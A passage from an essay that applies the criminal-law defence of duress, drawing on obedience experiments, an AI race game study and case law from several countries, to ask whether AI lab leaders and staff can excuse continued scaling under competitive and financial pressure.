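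In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) draws on historians' work in Milgram's archives to argue that Milgram adjusted the procedure until compliance was high, that interviewers pressed volunteers until they gave obedience as their reason, and that the well-known teaching film left out much of the resistance. He accepts that the experiments show how much a situation can affect people, but objects that psychologists turned them into a general verdict on human nature. If he is right, the 65 per cent obedience rate is closer to the most that a skilled experimenter could obtain than to a normal rate.

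A lab leader who pleads duress admits that the act was wrong, so one who says "I knew it was dangerous but had no choice" should be compared with the volunteers who were sure they were hurting someone. According to Perry and colleagues, those volunteers resisted more than the rest.

### Predicted and actual firmness

Before reporting his results, Milgram described the experiment in full to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave in it. On average they expected 1.2 per cent to go to 450 volts, and the highest guess was 3 per cent. Psychiatrists did no better, and Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that they predicted about one person in a thousand would give the highest shock.

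In 2012 Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and the psychologist Paul van Lange compared what one group of people did with what another group said they would do. An experimenter asked 149 students at a Dutch university to write a message encouraging others to join a sensory deprivation study that might harm them. The students could write it, refuse, or report the experimenter by ticking a box on an ethics committee's form and putting the form in a mailbox. Seventy-seven per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 people, only 4 per cent thought they would have obeyed.

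The students had little to lose by refusing, and to report they only had to tick a box and walk to a mailbox. Suspicion is not an obvious explanation either, because the researchers had removed 11 students who doubted the cover story. They found no significant personality differences between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. But only about 35 students resisted, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

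This is a problem for the drafters' rule about hypocrisy. Of the 138 people who made predictions, 96 per cent could have sincerely affirmed that they would resist the request in the experiment, yet fewer than a quarter of the people who faced it did. Most of the 138 were probably wrong about themselves rather than hypocritical. The drafters presumably wanted to stop judges from demanding more firmness than they had themselves, and a sincere but mistaken affirmation doesn't prevent that.

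A critic of the labs therefore needs better evidence than confidence in his own courage, such as having refused under similar pressure himself or being able to name people in similar jobs who did. Without that evidence, he can still say that he could have stopped, which is only a claim about ability. A driver who usually speeds is able to drive slowly, and 14 of Milgram's 40 men were able to stop. But the critic has little basis for claiming that he certainly would have stopped, so his blame should probably be milder.

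A lab's chief executive who promises to stop if its models become too dangerous is also predicting his own behavior. Like the 138, he may be sincere and still be wrong.

### An AI race played for small sums

Milgram's volunteers faced an authority, whereas lab leaders mainly complain about rivals. There is little direct evidence on how people trade safety against speed in a technological race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers recruited people online, put them in pairs and told each to act for a company racing the other's company for "technological supremacy".

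In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit of the game's currency if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split it if they tied.

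Unsafe choices carried a risk, but only for a player who won or tied. At the end, the computer worked out the player's chance of a "setback" as follows:

chance of setback = maximum risk × (rounds played Unsafe ÷ all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback, which wiped out all his earnings from the game. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average earnings of a player who made the same choice in every round.

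| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair who always chose Safe would have earned far more than a pair who always chose Unsafe. But someone who always chose Safe against a rival who chose Unsafe would almost certainly have lost the race. Lab leaders say they are in roughly that position.

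The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 58.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 64.0 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but players were not. A player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

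The rival's last move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice in the main analysis. In one of the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was smaller in the fuller models. It was smaller still, and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), in another model that accounted for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

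The paper's title mentions falling behind, but the evidence linking it to Unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with roughly one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in a similar model that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as proof of causation.

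The experiment gives some support to lab leaders who say they are reacting to their rivals. It does not test their firmness, because Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and gambling with your own £2 is not a wrong that needs excusing. People might be much more careful with strangers' lives than with their own winnings, or less careful, since somebody else would bear the loss. In the 90 per cent group, a player who stayed safe against a constantly unsafe rival also gave up only 1.4 units on average, about three pence, compared with matching him. Players who chose Unsafe there may have wanted to win or misjudged the odds, and it is hard to say they were under real pressure.

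### From volunteers to lab leaders

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) comes closer to the labs in one respect, because it surveyed people who build AI systems. It asked them about systems that they or their organisations had abandoned, and about cases where the organisation carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped. These cases can show how such decisions go wrong, but not how often people give way, because the respondents chose which cases to report.

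Milgram's experiments fit some people in an AI lab better than others. A senior researcher who improves part of a model that other people will train and release is fairly close to the volunteers who read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of those 40 continued to the end. Chief executives give more orders than they take, which makes them more like the volunteers who chose the shock level themselves. Only one in 40 of those went to the maximum, but they had no competitors or investors. A director can be the first colleague to refuse, and in the version where two colleagues refused, 36 of 40 volunteers stopped before the end.

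Executives also have more time than Milgram's volunteers, who had to decide within seconds, in a strange room, with each shock only slightly stronger than the last. An executive can think for months and plan how to refuse before the pressure arrives, so he can't say he was caught by surprise. But labs also move in steps, and he may spend those months finding reasons to take the next one. Advisers could help him by telling him to stop or harm him by urging him on. None of these experiments compared rich people with poor ones or made refusal expensive, so they can't show how someone behaves when a fortune or a company is at stake. Lab leaders are also an unusual group who chose their work, and they may be bolder than the volunteers or more attached to winning.

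A perfect experiment on executives would show how many of them yield, but even a high rate would not establish that they had an excuse. In Milgram's experiments, 37 of 40 volunteers yielded when someone else pressed the switch, and only 12 of 40 did when they had to hold the victim's hand to the shock plate. Distance from the victim made it easier to go on, but the experimenter put the same pressure on both groups, so the first had no better excuse than the second. The people an AI model might harm are even further away, and most are strangers to the person who decides to train it.

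## Which facts about a person count, and whether office raises the standard

Milgram's volunteers were ordinary working men, and a chief executive could fairly object to being compared with them. Under the Code, a jury compares a defendant with a person of reasonable firmness "in his situation", so much depends on which facts count as part of that situation. The chief executive may be ill, or hate confrontation. He also runs a company, which could help or hurt his defense. Judges readily count age and bodily health, but they disagree about how much of a defendant's psychology to count.

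### Health counts and temperament does not

Richard DeMarco lived in Pennsylvania with his sister and her boyfriend, Frank Larwa. In February 1998 Larwa told the police that Salvatore Zarcone had come to the house, threatened him and damaged his two cars. DeMarco supported the story, first to a police officer and then at a preliminary hearing. At Zarcone's trial that November, DeMarco testified instead that Zarcone had never been there, that Larwa had vandalised his own cars, and that Larwa had choked DeMarco and shot him with a BB gun to make him lie. The jury acquitted Zarcone, and prosecutors charged DeMarco with perjury.

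DeMarco had seizures and a metal plate in his head, and his mother testified that he would never develop intellectually beyond about third-grade level (age eight or nine). His wife had heard Larwa threaten to kill him or take away his social security cheques. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that duress did not apply, because DeMarco could have spoken to the police or moved out. The jury convicted him, and he received one to two years in prison for the perjury.

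Pennsylvania's supreme court ordered a new trial in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Richard DeMarco*. The state's statute follows the Code, and Nigro (2002) explained how a jury should read the phrase "in his situation". The physical facts that count are what the drafters called "stark, tangible factors". The jury should ignore a defendant's temperament, intelligence, courage and moral fortitude, but it may consider a "gross and verifiable" mental disability. DeMarco's seizures and disability therefore counted, as did his lack of transport and of enough money to live elsewhere.

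Eakin (2002), in *Commonwealth v. DeMarco (Concurring Opinion)*, agreed that DeMarco should have a new trial but objected that his colleagues had made the accused's own mental firmness part of the test. He feared that experts would tell juries, with hindsight, what a particular defendant could resist, which is for the jury to decide.

An English court had been stricter six years earlier. Cecil Bowen bought electrical goods on credit on about forty occasions, made few of the payments and ran up about £20,000. He claimed two men in a pub had threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he got the goods for them. A psychologist put his IQ at 68 and his reading age at under seven, though the prosecution's psychologist suspected he was faking. Bowen's lawyer argued that low intelligence might have made it harder for him to seek help from the police. In *Regina v Cecil Bowen*, Stuart-Smith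 (1996) answered that a low IQ, short of mental impairment, does not make people less courageous, and the court upheld the conviction.

This does not quite answer the lawyer's point. She was talking about Bowen's ability to find a way out, and someone can be brave and still not know how to get help. Some facts about a person weaken his will, while others make the threat worse or leave him fewer ways to avoid it. A threat to break a finger is more serious for a concert pianist than for most people, however brave the pianist is. DeMarco's lack of money and transport was of the second sort, and a judge can take it into account without lowering the standard of firmness.

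### The English cases

The English test for duress comes from *R v Graham* (1982), in which the defendant had taken part in a killing and said he was afraid of a man called King. The jury must ask whether the defendant reasonably believed that he had good cause to fear death or serious injury. If so, it asks whether "a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the characteristics of the defendant" would have responded in the same way. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed in *R v Howe* (1987) that the test is objective. But the courts had still not settled which of the defendant's characteristics the person of reasonable firmness shares.

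Over the following years the Court of Appeal mostly kept the list of relevant characteristics short. In *R v Horne* it refused to let a psychiatrist testify that the defendant was unusually pliable, because a firm person who gives in easily would be "a contradiction in terms". In *R v Hegarty* it excluded medical reports that described the defendant as "emotionally unstable". In *R v Emery*, however, a mother whose baby had died from abuse said that the child's father had terrorised her until she could no longer act independently of him, and the court thought that doctors could explain how prolonged abuse produces this kind of helplessness.

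Stuart-Smith summarised the cases in *Bowen*. A jury may consider age, pregnancy, serious physical disability and a recognised psychiatric condition, and possibly sex, though he said many women would think they had as much moral courage as men. It cannot consider that the defendant was merely timid or suggestible, or that drink or drugs had weakened him. He thought only age and sex would matter in most cases.

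The line between illness and temperament is not very stable, because post-traumatic stress disorder may count when it makes someone less able to resist. Two people may find it equally hard to stand up to a bully, but only the one with a diagnosis can use that difficulty in their defence. In another of these cases, a judge admitted that it is difficult to separate personal characteristics. The best defence of the rule is that a diagnosis gives a court something to check, while almost anyone facing prison can claim to be nervous.

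England's Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, proposed letting juries consider a defendant's personal vulnerability, because it thought that punishing the "objectively weak" was futile and set unrealistically high standards. It later suggested instead that juries should consider all of a defendant's circumstances except those affecting his capacity to withstand duress. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006) reviewed these arguments and provisionally recommended allowing for mental conditions but not for timidity, since people should not give way to their fears at the expense of innocent victims.

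A uniform standard also raises a problem of fairness. Nisbet and Larsen, in *Normativity and the Ordinary Person Formula*, report the Australian lawyer Eric Colvin's objection that holding everyone to the same standard makes conviction more likely for people who are less able to meet it. They favour a common minimum standard themselves, but warn that the "ordinary person" can easily become an ordinary middle-class person, who among other things trusts the police. A jury of such people might wonder why a frightened defendant did not simply phone for help.

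*R v Hasan* is the leading modern case. Aytach Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted breaking into a house with a knife to steal from a safe, but claimed that the woman's boyfriend, who had a reputation as a violent drug dealer, had threatened his family. The trial judge asked whether a reasonable person of Hasan's "age and background" would have been forced to do the same, and told the jurors they need not imagine "a saint" (Bingham, 2005). "Background" is a vaguer word than any on Stuart-Smith's list and could include a person's work.

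In *Hasan*, the House of Lords tightened the defence of duress. A defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors, adds that he loses the defence if he mixed with criminals and "ought reasonably to have foreseen" a risk of violent threats. The trial judge had asked only whether Hasan knew that threats were likely.

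Reasonable belief matters for lab leaders because much of their plea concerns what rivals are about to do. A chief executive who rushes a model into training because of a rumour about another lab may be sincere, but he needs better grounds than a rumour. Past experience can provide such grounds. In *Chakkira Wonnum v. State of Delaware*, a seventeen-year-old had shot a man dead during a robbery after her boyfriend put a loaded revolver in her purse and told her to rob someone. He made no explicit threat that day, but she testified that he had beaten her for refusing an earlier robbery. The majority held that a threat can be implied and that the jury should have considered duress, although a dissenting judge thought she could have sought refuge once she had left him. Similarly, a researcher who has seen her lab dismiss people for raising safety concerns has some reason to interpret a polite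 request as a threat.

Under any of these rules, the chief executive could cite a serious illness but not his dislike of confrontation. That seems right for a moral judgment too. If he knew he was timid and took charge of a dangerous project anyway, his timidity explains his failure without excusing much of it, though we might still think less badly of him than of a bold man who gave in.

### Firefighters, soldiers and section 35

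The judges in these cases did not ask whether a defendant's job required extra firmness. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code allows for that question. In the translation Finkelstein uses, a person acts "without guilt" if he breaks the law to avert a present danger to the life, limb or liberty of himself, a relative or someone close to him. *Duress by threats in German law* explains that the danger may come from another person or from nature. Section 34, which deals with justification, also covers property and honour.

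The excuse in section 35 is not available if the person "should be expected to cope with the danger", in particular because he brought it about or has "a special legal obligation". Firefighters and soldiers are the standard examples of people with such an obligation. A frightened resident who escapes a burning building by pushing a stranger away from the only safe exit might be excused if the stranger dies, but a firefighter on duty who did the same would not. The section is in one respect stricter for people with such obligations than for those who caused the danger, because a court may reduce only the second group's sentences.

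This extra firmness is the role demand of the office, which Finkelstein explains by the duties the person has taken on. A firefighter's duties require her to set aside some very personal preferences, and an official may have to consider only the welfare of society, whereas we don't usually condemn private people for putting their own families first. Training also matters, since soldiers can learn to withstand torture. Judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal relied partly on the firmness expected of soldiers when they denied a full defence to Dražen Erdemović, who had shot prisoners under threat of death.

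The legal philosopher John Gardner gives a more general reason in *The Gist of Excuses*. He argues that it is misleading to insist that criminal law judges actions and not character, because it often judges actions by standards of character such as courage, carefulness, honesty and self-discipline. Judging an action this way is different from judging the whole person, since a generally honest man can act dishonestly once. Gardner thinks someone has an excuse if he lived up to the standards of character that apply to him, and that those standards vary with his role. For example, a police officer may have no excuse for running away from a man with a knife, though a shopkeeper would.

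Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, describes an excuse as a second-best explanation, in which the person admits that he was not justified but can still give reasons that make sense of what he did. His office affects which reasons are good enough. A resident who flees a fire can explain it by saying he was afraid, but that explanation is not enough for a firefighter, who accepted the job knowing that there would be fires.

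The example also suggests that a role raises the standard only for the pressures that come with it. We expect a firefighter to be unusually firm when facing a fire, but not necessarily when a kidnapper has taken her daughter. If leading an AI lab also demands unusual firmness, that demand should cover pressures that belong to the work, such as impatient investors and a rival's launch. It gives no reason to expect more of lab leaders than of anyone else if someone threatens their children.

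### The argument for a raised standard

No statute or court has put lab leaders in the same class as firefighters, so the case for doing so has to be a moral one:

1. They sought the office.
2. The office gives them unusual power over other people's safety.
3. They know about the danger.
4. They claim to be fit to manage it.
5. Their employers pay them for their judgement.
6. People of whom all this is true should withstand the pressures of their work better than an ordinary person would.

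Someone who sought an office, and could have done something else, has less ground to complain that its burdens are unfair. Choice is not strictly necessary for a higher standard, since armies expect firmness from conscripts too, and it is certainly not sufficient, since a baker also chose his trade. It also justifies only the burdens that a person could have foreseen. A researcher who joined a small laboratory to study an interesting problem may not have expected it to become one of a few companies racing to build systems that their own makers fear. She did choose to stay, but by then leaving may have become much harder.

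Lab leaders' power is a stronger reason to raise the standard. The people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot inspect it or switch it off, and most will not know that the lab is training it. They depend on the lab's leaders much as passengers depend on a ship's captain. Lab leaders may reply that they have little power, because a rival would build a similar system if they stopped. But a chief executive can still decide what his own lab trains. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the world is safer with his lab in front, which assumes that his decisions make a large difference.

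It is easy to show that the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction knew of the danger. But their knowledge may not belong in an argument about office. Knowing how dangerous an act is makes the act worse, and the duress test already accounts for that through the seriousness of the wrong, so also using knowledge to raise the standard of firmness would count it twice. Knowledge matters separately only because it gives people time to plan a refusal. The argument doesn't cover a leader who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny, but he doesn't need an excuse, since he doesn't admit to doing wrong.

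The strongest reason to hold lab leaders to a higher standard is probably their own claim to be fit for the job. A swimmer who sits down in the lifeguard's chair takes on a duty other swimmers don't have, because people on the beach will now rely on her and may not keep watch themselves. Lab leaders ask governments and the public for similar trust when they say that they are careful and so should be the ones to build this technology. How many people have relied on them is debatable, and their claim may concern technical skill more than courage. But being fit to manage a dangerous system includes being able to stop when it becomes too dangerous. A leader who asks for trust by claiming to be careful, and later pleads that nobody could have held out against the competition, is admitting that he was never fit in the way he claimed.

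Pay adds much less. Volunteer firefighters earn nothing for their work and still have duties at a fire, and earning more doesn't make anyone braver. The work a person is paid to do matters more. Companies hire senior executives to make difficult decisions under competing pressures from investors, staff and rivals. Those pressures would unnerve most people who faced them for the first time, but they are an ordinary part of an executive's job, just as heat and smoke are part of a firefighter's.

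The argument therefore rests mainly on power and the claim to be fit, while choice removes an objection. The argument supports a higher standard but does not establish how much higher, and the increase should be smaller for someone to whom only some of the premises apply.

### Objections to the comparison

The German rule requires a *legal* obligation, and lab leaders can point out that no law or oath imposes one on them. A firefighter has a contract, training, a chain of command and rules about when a building is too dangerous to enter, so she knows roughly how much anyone can ask of her. If critics can invent an equivalent duty for lab leaders, they could presumably do the same for any profession they dislike.

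The lack of written rules does make it harder to tell where a leader's duty ends, and a fair judge should give him the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. But many moral duties are not set out in law. A man who offers to look after a neighbour's child for the afternoon has signed nothing, but we would still expect him to wade into a cold pond if she fell in. A lab can also supply the missing rules by publishing the conditions under which it will stop, and a leader who helped write them is much closer to someone who has taken an oath.

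Directors have a different complaint. Their office already carries duties to the company and its investors, so firmness towards the public might be disloyal to the people whose money they manage. The conflict is real, and a director who faces a lawsuit or removal for refusing is under more pressure than one who does not. But investors have no right to expose strangers to a serious danger for profit, so they cannot oblige a director to do it for them, just as a client cannot oblige a lawyer to forge a document. Company law also commonly gives directors considerable discretion to judge what serves the company. Some labs, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects.

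The comparison with firefighters raises a third difficulty. A firefighter's role requires her to risk her own safety, but an executive who carries on puts other people at risk, and stopping would put him in no physical danger. It might seem odd to apply a standard about courage in the face of death to a man who fears losing a market.

A better comparison is an airline pilot whose employer wants him to take off with ice on the wings. The passengers' lives depend on him, and we expect him to refuse even if he loses his job. Unlike the executive, he has the support of aviation law, and he shares the danger, which gives him a selfish reason to be careful. But the example shows that role demand applies to people who control a danger to others as well as to people who face danger on others' behalf. Those who control a danger need carefulness and self-discipline, which are on Gardner's list beside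 courage. The difference between the firefighter and the executive counts against the executive, because his office requires a smaller sacrifice. If we may expect a firefighter to risk her life for strangers, it is not obviously too much to expect an executive to risk his position for them.

### The founder, the researcher and the outside director

The argument is strongest against a founder who still runs the company. He created the office he holds, chose the investors and told them what he would build. He has more control than anyone over what the lab trains, and he has usually argued publicly that the lab is in safe hands. Under a rule like the one in *Hasan*, he also ought to have foreseen the pressure to go faster. He should get no allowance for an anxious or combative temperament, but the same allowance as anyone else for a serious illness or for threats unrelated to business.

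A salaried researcher chose her work and may understand the danger better than the founder does, but she shares her power with many colleagues and has seldom told the public that she can keep the technology safe. So her standard should normally be close to that of an ordinary person of reasonable firmness, though it rises with her responsibilities. A senior researcher who decides whether a model has passed its safety tests holds an office very like the pilot's, because the purpose of her job is to resist pressure to approve a model that has failed.

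Suppose that her right to live in the country depends on her job, as it does on many American work visas. If she loses the job, she may have to leave unless another employer sponsors her in time, and her partner and children may have to go too. Like DeMarco's lack of money and transport, this makes refusal harder and leaves her fewer ways out. It is part of her circumstances rather than her courage, so a judge who ignores temperament should still count it. It should count for less if she is a well-known researcher with offers from several other employers than if she is a junior one whose home country is at war. The visa also helps her defense only for acts that she could not refuse without risking her job. If she could have asked for a different project and stayed, she had a way out that she did not use.

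Outside directors sit on the board without working for the company, and usually have careers and incomes elsewhere. Many joined by invitation rather than seeking the post. They may meet only a few times a year and know only what the executives tell them about a model, which can make their mistakes easier to forgive. But this does little to support a claim that they acted under pressure. Directors who suspect that the executives are hiding a danger can ask questions, and their livelihoods rarely depend on staying silent. A director who represents a large investor has more to lose, but accepted that conflict when joining the board.

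A director who votes for a dangerous model may therefore do less wrong than the founder who proposed it and still have a weaker excuse. Boards have outside directors partly so that someone can say no to the chief executive without fear of losing their salary. Outside directors who give in to the same pressure as the chief executive have failed at the part of the job that their independence best equipped them to do.

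## What AI lab leaders stand to lose by resisting

A chief executive who declines to train the next model may lose money, his job and perhaps his company, but nobody threatens his life. Researchers and directors who refuse can suffer similar losses. Many criminal defendants have feared losing a job or a fortune, and courts have seldom thought such fears strong enough to excuse a crime.

### Threats to jobs and property

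In *Toscano*, Pashman found that courts in older cases had assumed "as a matter of law" that a threat to destroy property could not overcome the will of a person of ordinary courage. Judges decided this, so juries never weighed how bad the loss would have been. For the loss of a job, he cited *People v. Ricker* (Illinois, 1970) and *Moore v. State* (Alabama, 1930). He also listed the treason case of Iva Toguri D'Aquino, an American who broadcast for Japan during the Second World War, in which a threat to withhold food rations was not enough.

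He offered two more cases only for comparison, perhaps because hardship can occur without anyone making a threat. In *United States v. Palmer* (1972), a defendant who was in the United States illegally pleaded the prospect of "financial ruin". The defendant in *State v. Gann* (1976), a North Dakota case, pleaded economic need, including the need to support a family.

In 1912, a Kentucky court was more sympathetic to a tenant farmer named Reffitt, who entered an illegal transaction after people threatened to hurt him and destroy his crop. The judges stressed that neither civil nor military authorities had been able to protect people like him. But he feared violence as well as ruin, so the case doesn't show that a threat to the crop alone would have been enough.

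The Code's drafters also left out threats to property and reputation because they thought such threats would not overcome a reasonably firm person. That prediction is doubtful, since people commit fraud to save failing businesses, and most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they had nothing to lose by refusing. The Code, as Carolina Academic Press explains, no longer requires the threat to be deadly. Oddly, then, a jury may consider a threat to break a man's arm but not a threat to bankrupt him, even though many people would find bankruptcy worse.

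The rule makes more sense as a judgment about what people ought to put up with. Someone who loses a job can usually find another, and even bankruptcy leaves a person alive and free to start again. Millions of people suffer such losses and don't harm others to avoid them. If financial pressure were an excuse, nearly every embezzler could claim it.

Australia's federal criminal code deals with the problem differently. Attorney-General's Department's *10.2 Duress*, a guide for lawyers, explains that the code places no restriction on the kind of harm threatened. The defendant must reasonably believe that:

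- someone has made a threat and will carry it out unless he commits an offence;
- he has no reasonable way to make the threat ineffective;
- committing the offence is a reasonable response to it.

The Australian code follows an argument by the legal scholar Stanley Yeo that the crime a threatener demands need not be related to the kind of threat he makes. A blackmailer can use the same photograph to demand a forged signature or a murder. On this view, it is better to ask whether the response was reasonable than to exclude some threats in advance. The guide adds that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm instead of committing the offence.

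Under the Australian rule, a chief executive could at least ask a court to consider the loss of his company, but he would have trouble with the first condition. A rival about to release a better model makes no demand of him and will release it whatever he does. An investor who says "train it or we withdraw our money" does make a threat, though withdrawing the money may be lawful. Even then, the chief executive would have to show that exposing strangers to a catastrophe was a reasonable way to keep his funding.

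### Flick, Krupp and I.G. Farben

The closest precedents for executives come from Nuremberg, where American military tribunals tried the leaders of three German industrial companies in 1947 and 1948. The charges included using foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates as forced labour. Many defendants pleaded necessity, which in these judgments covered much of what American law calls duress. They said the Nazi state had set their production quotas and assigned them workers, and would have treated a refusal as sabotage.

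The first judgment concerned Friedrich Flick, who controlled a large coal and steel group, and five of his associates. The tribunal accepted that the state's police and officials were always at hand to punish anyone who obstructed its labour programme, and it acquitted four of the six on the forced labour charge for that reason. But it convicted Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss, because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger production quota of railway freight cars for one of their plants and obtained Russian prisoners to help build them. The judges found that the plant's managers had done this on their own initiative, to keep the plant near full capacity, and not out of fear.

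The tribunal that tried the directors of I.G. Farben, a chemical company, applied a similar rule. It held that a government order supports a plea of necessity only if it deprives a person of a moral choice. The plea fails if he was responsible for the order, went further than it required or acted on his own initiative. The tribunal acquitted most of the defendants of forced labour but convicted five, mainly over the factory that the company built beside the Auschwitz concentration camp. One of the five, Otto Ambros, had helped to choose the site. Judge Paul Hebert dissented. He thought that the whole managing board had cooperated willingly and that the majority had been far too ready to believe the directors had no choice.

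The Krupp tribunal was much stricter. It convicted Alfried Krupp, who owned the steel and arms company, and ten of his eleven fellow defendants of using forced labour. The judges found that the company had been eager for such workers, so the state had not overpowered anybody's will. Even if Krupp would have lost control of his plant and his officials would have lost their posts by resisting, the judges found it hard to see how necessity could justify a choice in the defendants' own favour and against victims "who had no choice at all in the matter". They added that even if the defendants had been sent to a concentration camp, they would have been no worse off than the people they had put to work.

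These remarks nearly settle how far the threat of losing a job or a company can excuse someone whose victims face slavery and death. They leave the question open for lab leaders, who create a risk of harm and may be trying hard to reduce it, whereas the industrialists used forced labourers, some of whom died. The tribunals also applied international criminal law, and the Krupp judges asked how the pressure had affected each defendant's own will, not how it would have affected a reasonably firm person.

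The pressure also differed, and the difference weakens the lab leaders' case. The Nazi state imprisoned and killed people who defied it, yet the tribunals rejected the plea of coercion from defendants who had shared the state's aims. Investors cannot imprison or kill a chief executive who defies them.

The rule about initiative applies best to lab leaders. A leader who matches a rival's release to avoid losing customers can say he was reacting. One who seeks more computing power than any rival has, or announces a schedule nobody forced on him, is acting more like Weiss when he asked for the larger quota. In a race, reaction and initiative are hard to tell apart, since every lab can describe its own initiative as a response to another's. A critic would need to determine who moved first in particular decisions.

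### What executives, researchers and directors can lose

For an executive, the most obvious loss is the company's place in the market. Customers who depend on a model for their work may not wait while its maker pauses. There is little direct evidence of how many would leave, but one episode is suggestive. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic brought the models back. The company told investors that such measures could significantly harm its reputation. Still, it survived the withdrawal and sold shares to the public five months later. Customers might be less patient if a company stopped by choice, or for much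 longer.

Funding is a more serious worry, because labs spend money long before they earn it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling its shares. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, although a net loss is an accounting figure and need not match the cash a company has spent. It had also promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power:

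| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |

The SpaceXAI agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of that year. Revenue may have grown a lot since then, but a long pause in selling new models could leave the company with bills it could not pay.

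This pressure could ruin a company, but the company's leaders created much of it themselves. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made or amended the SpaceXAI agreements while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Someone who signs a contract that makes stopping unaffordable deserves less sympathy when he later says he can't afford to stop. Amodei could answer that a lab without computing power would have no influence over how fast the industry moves, but that argument defends the decision to sign rather than excusing a later failure to stop.

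Leaders also hold shares. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling shares at $83 each, and the price closed at $97.17 that day. An employee with 50,000 shares would have held about $4.86 million at the close. If the company then announced a pause and the price halved, she would lose about $2.4 million.

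She would also still have more than $2 million. A judge assessing how hard a loss is to bear has to consider how much the person would have left as well as how much they would lose. A founder whose fortune falls from $2 billion to $1 billion loses far more than a junior researcher who gives up $200,000, but the founder's daily life need not change, whereas the researcher may have been counting on that money for a house. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

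Researchers also risk their careers. A lab can dismiss someone who refuses to work on a model or move her to a project nobody cares about, and few other places have enough computing power for the same research. Her skills are scarce, so she can probably find well-paid work elsewhere unless her visa or family makes it hard to leave. She may find it hardest to replace the work itself, her colleagues and the chance to influence a technology she thinks important. A criminal court would not count the loss of these things in her favour, but someone judging her morally can give it some weight.

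Outside directors have less money at stake, but they often mention the risk of being sued. Delaware, where many American companies register, is especially lenient towards the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. When they balance profit against the public interest, they meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and do not reach a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Refusing to release a model because it might kill people would surely meet that standard. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, investors holding as little as $2 million worth of shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a director may well be sued but is much less likely to lose.

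Investors may also complain that a company misled them, though Anthropic has warned its investors about the risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology, and that it also listed risks connected with Amodei's reputation. The Hindustan Times adds that the filing described Anthropic's approach as different from that of a typical company. People who buy shares after reading this can hardly claim to be surprised if the company has to stop.

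Removal is a more realistic fear for both executives and directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode shows that directors can quickly lose their seats when they oppose a popular chief executive, though it is not a clear example of refusing to scale, because the board did not give safety as its reason. Losing a board seat this way is embarrassing but seldom ruinous for an outside director with another career.

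### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Most of this pressure is diffuse, with nobody in particular demanding that a leader give in. In February 2026, however, Anthropic faced something much closer to an ordinary threat, with a demand, a deadline and a stated penalty. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

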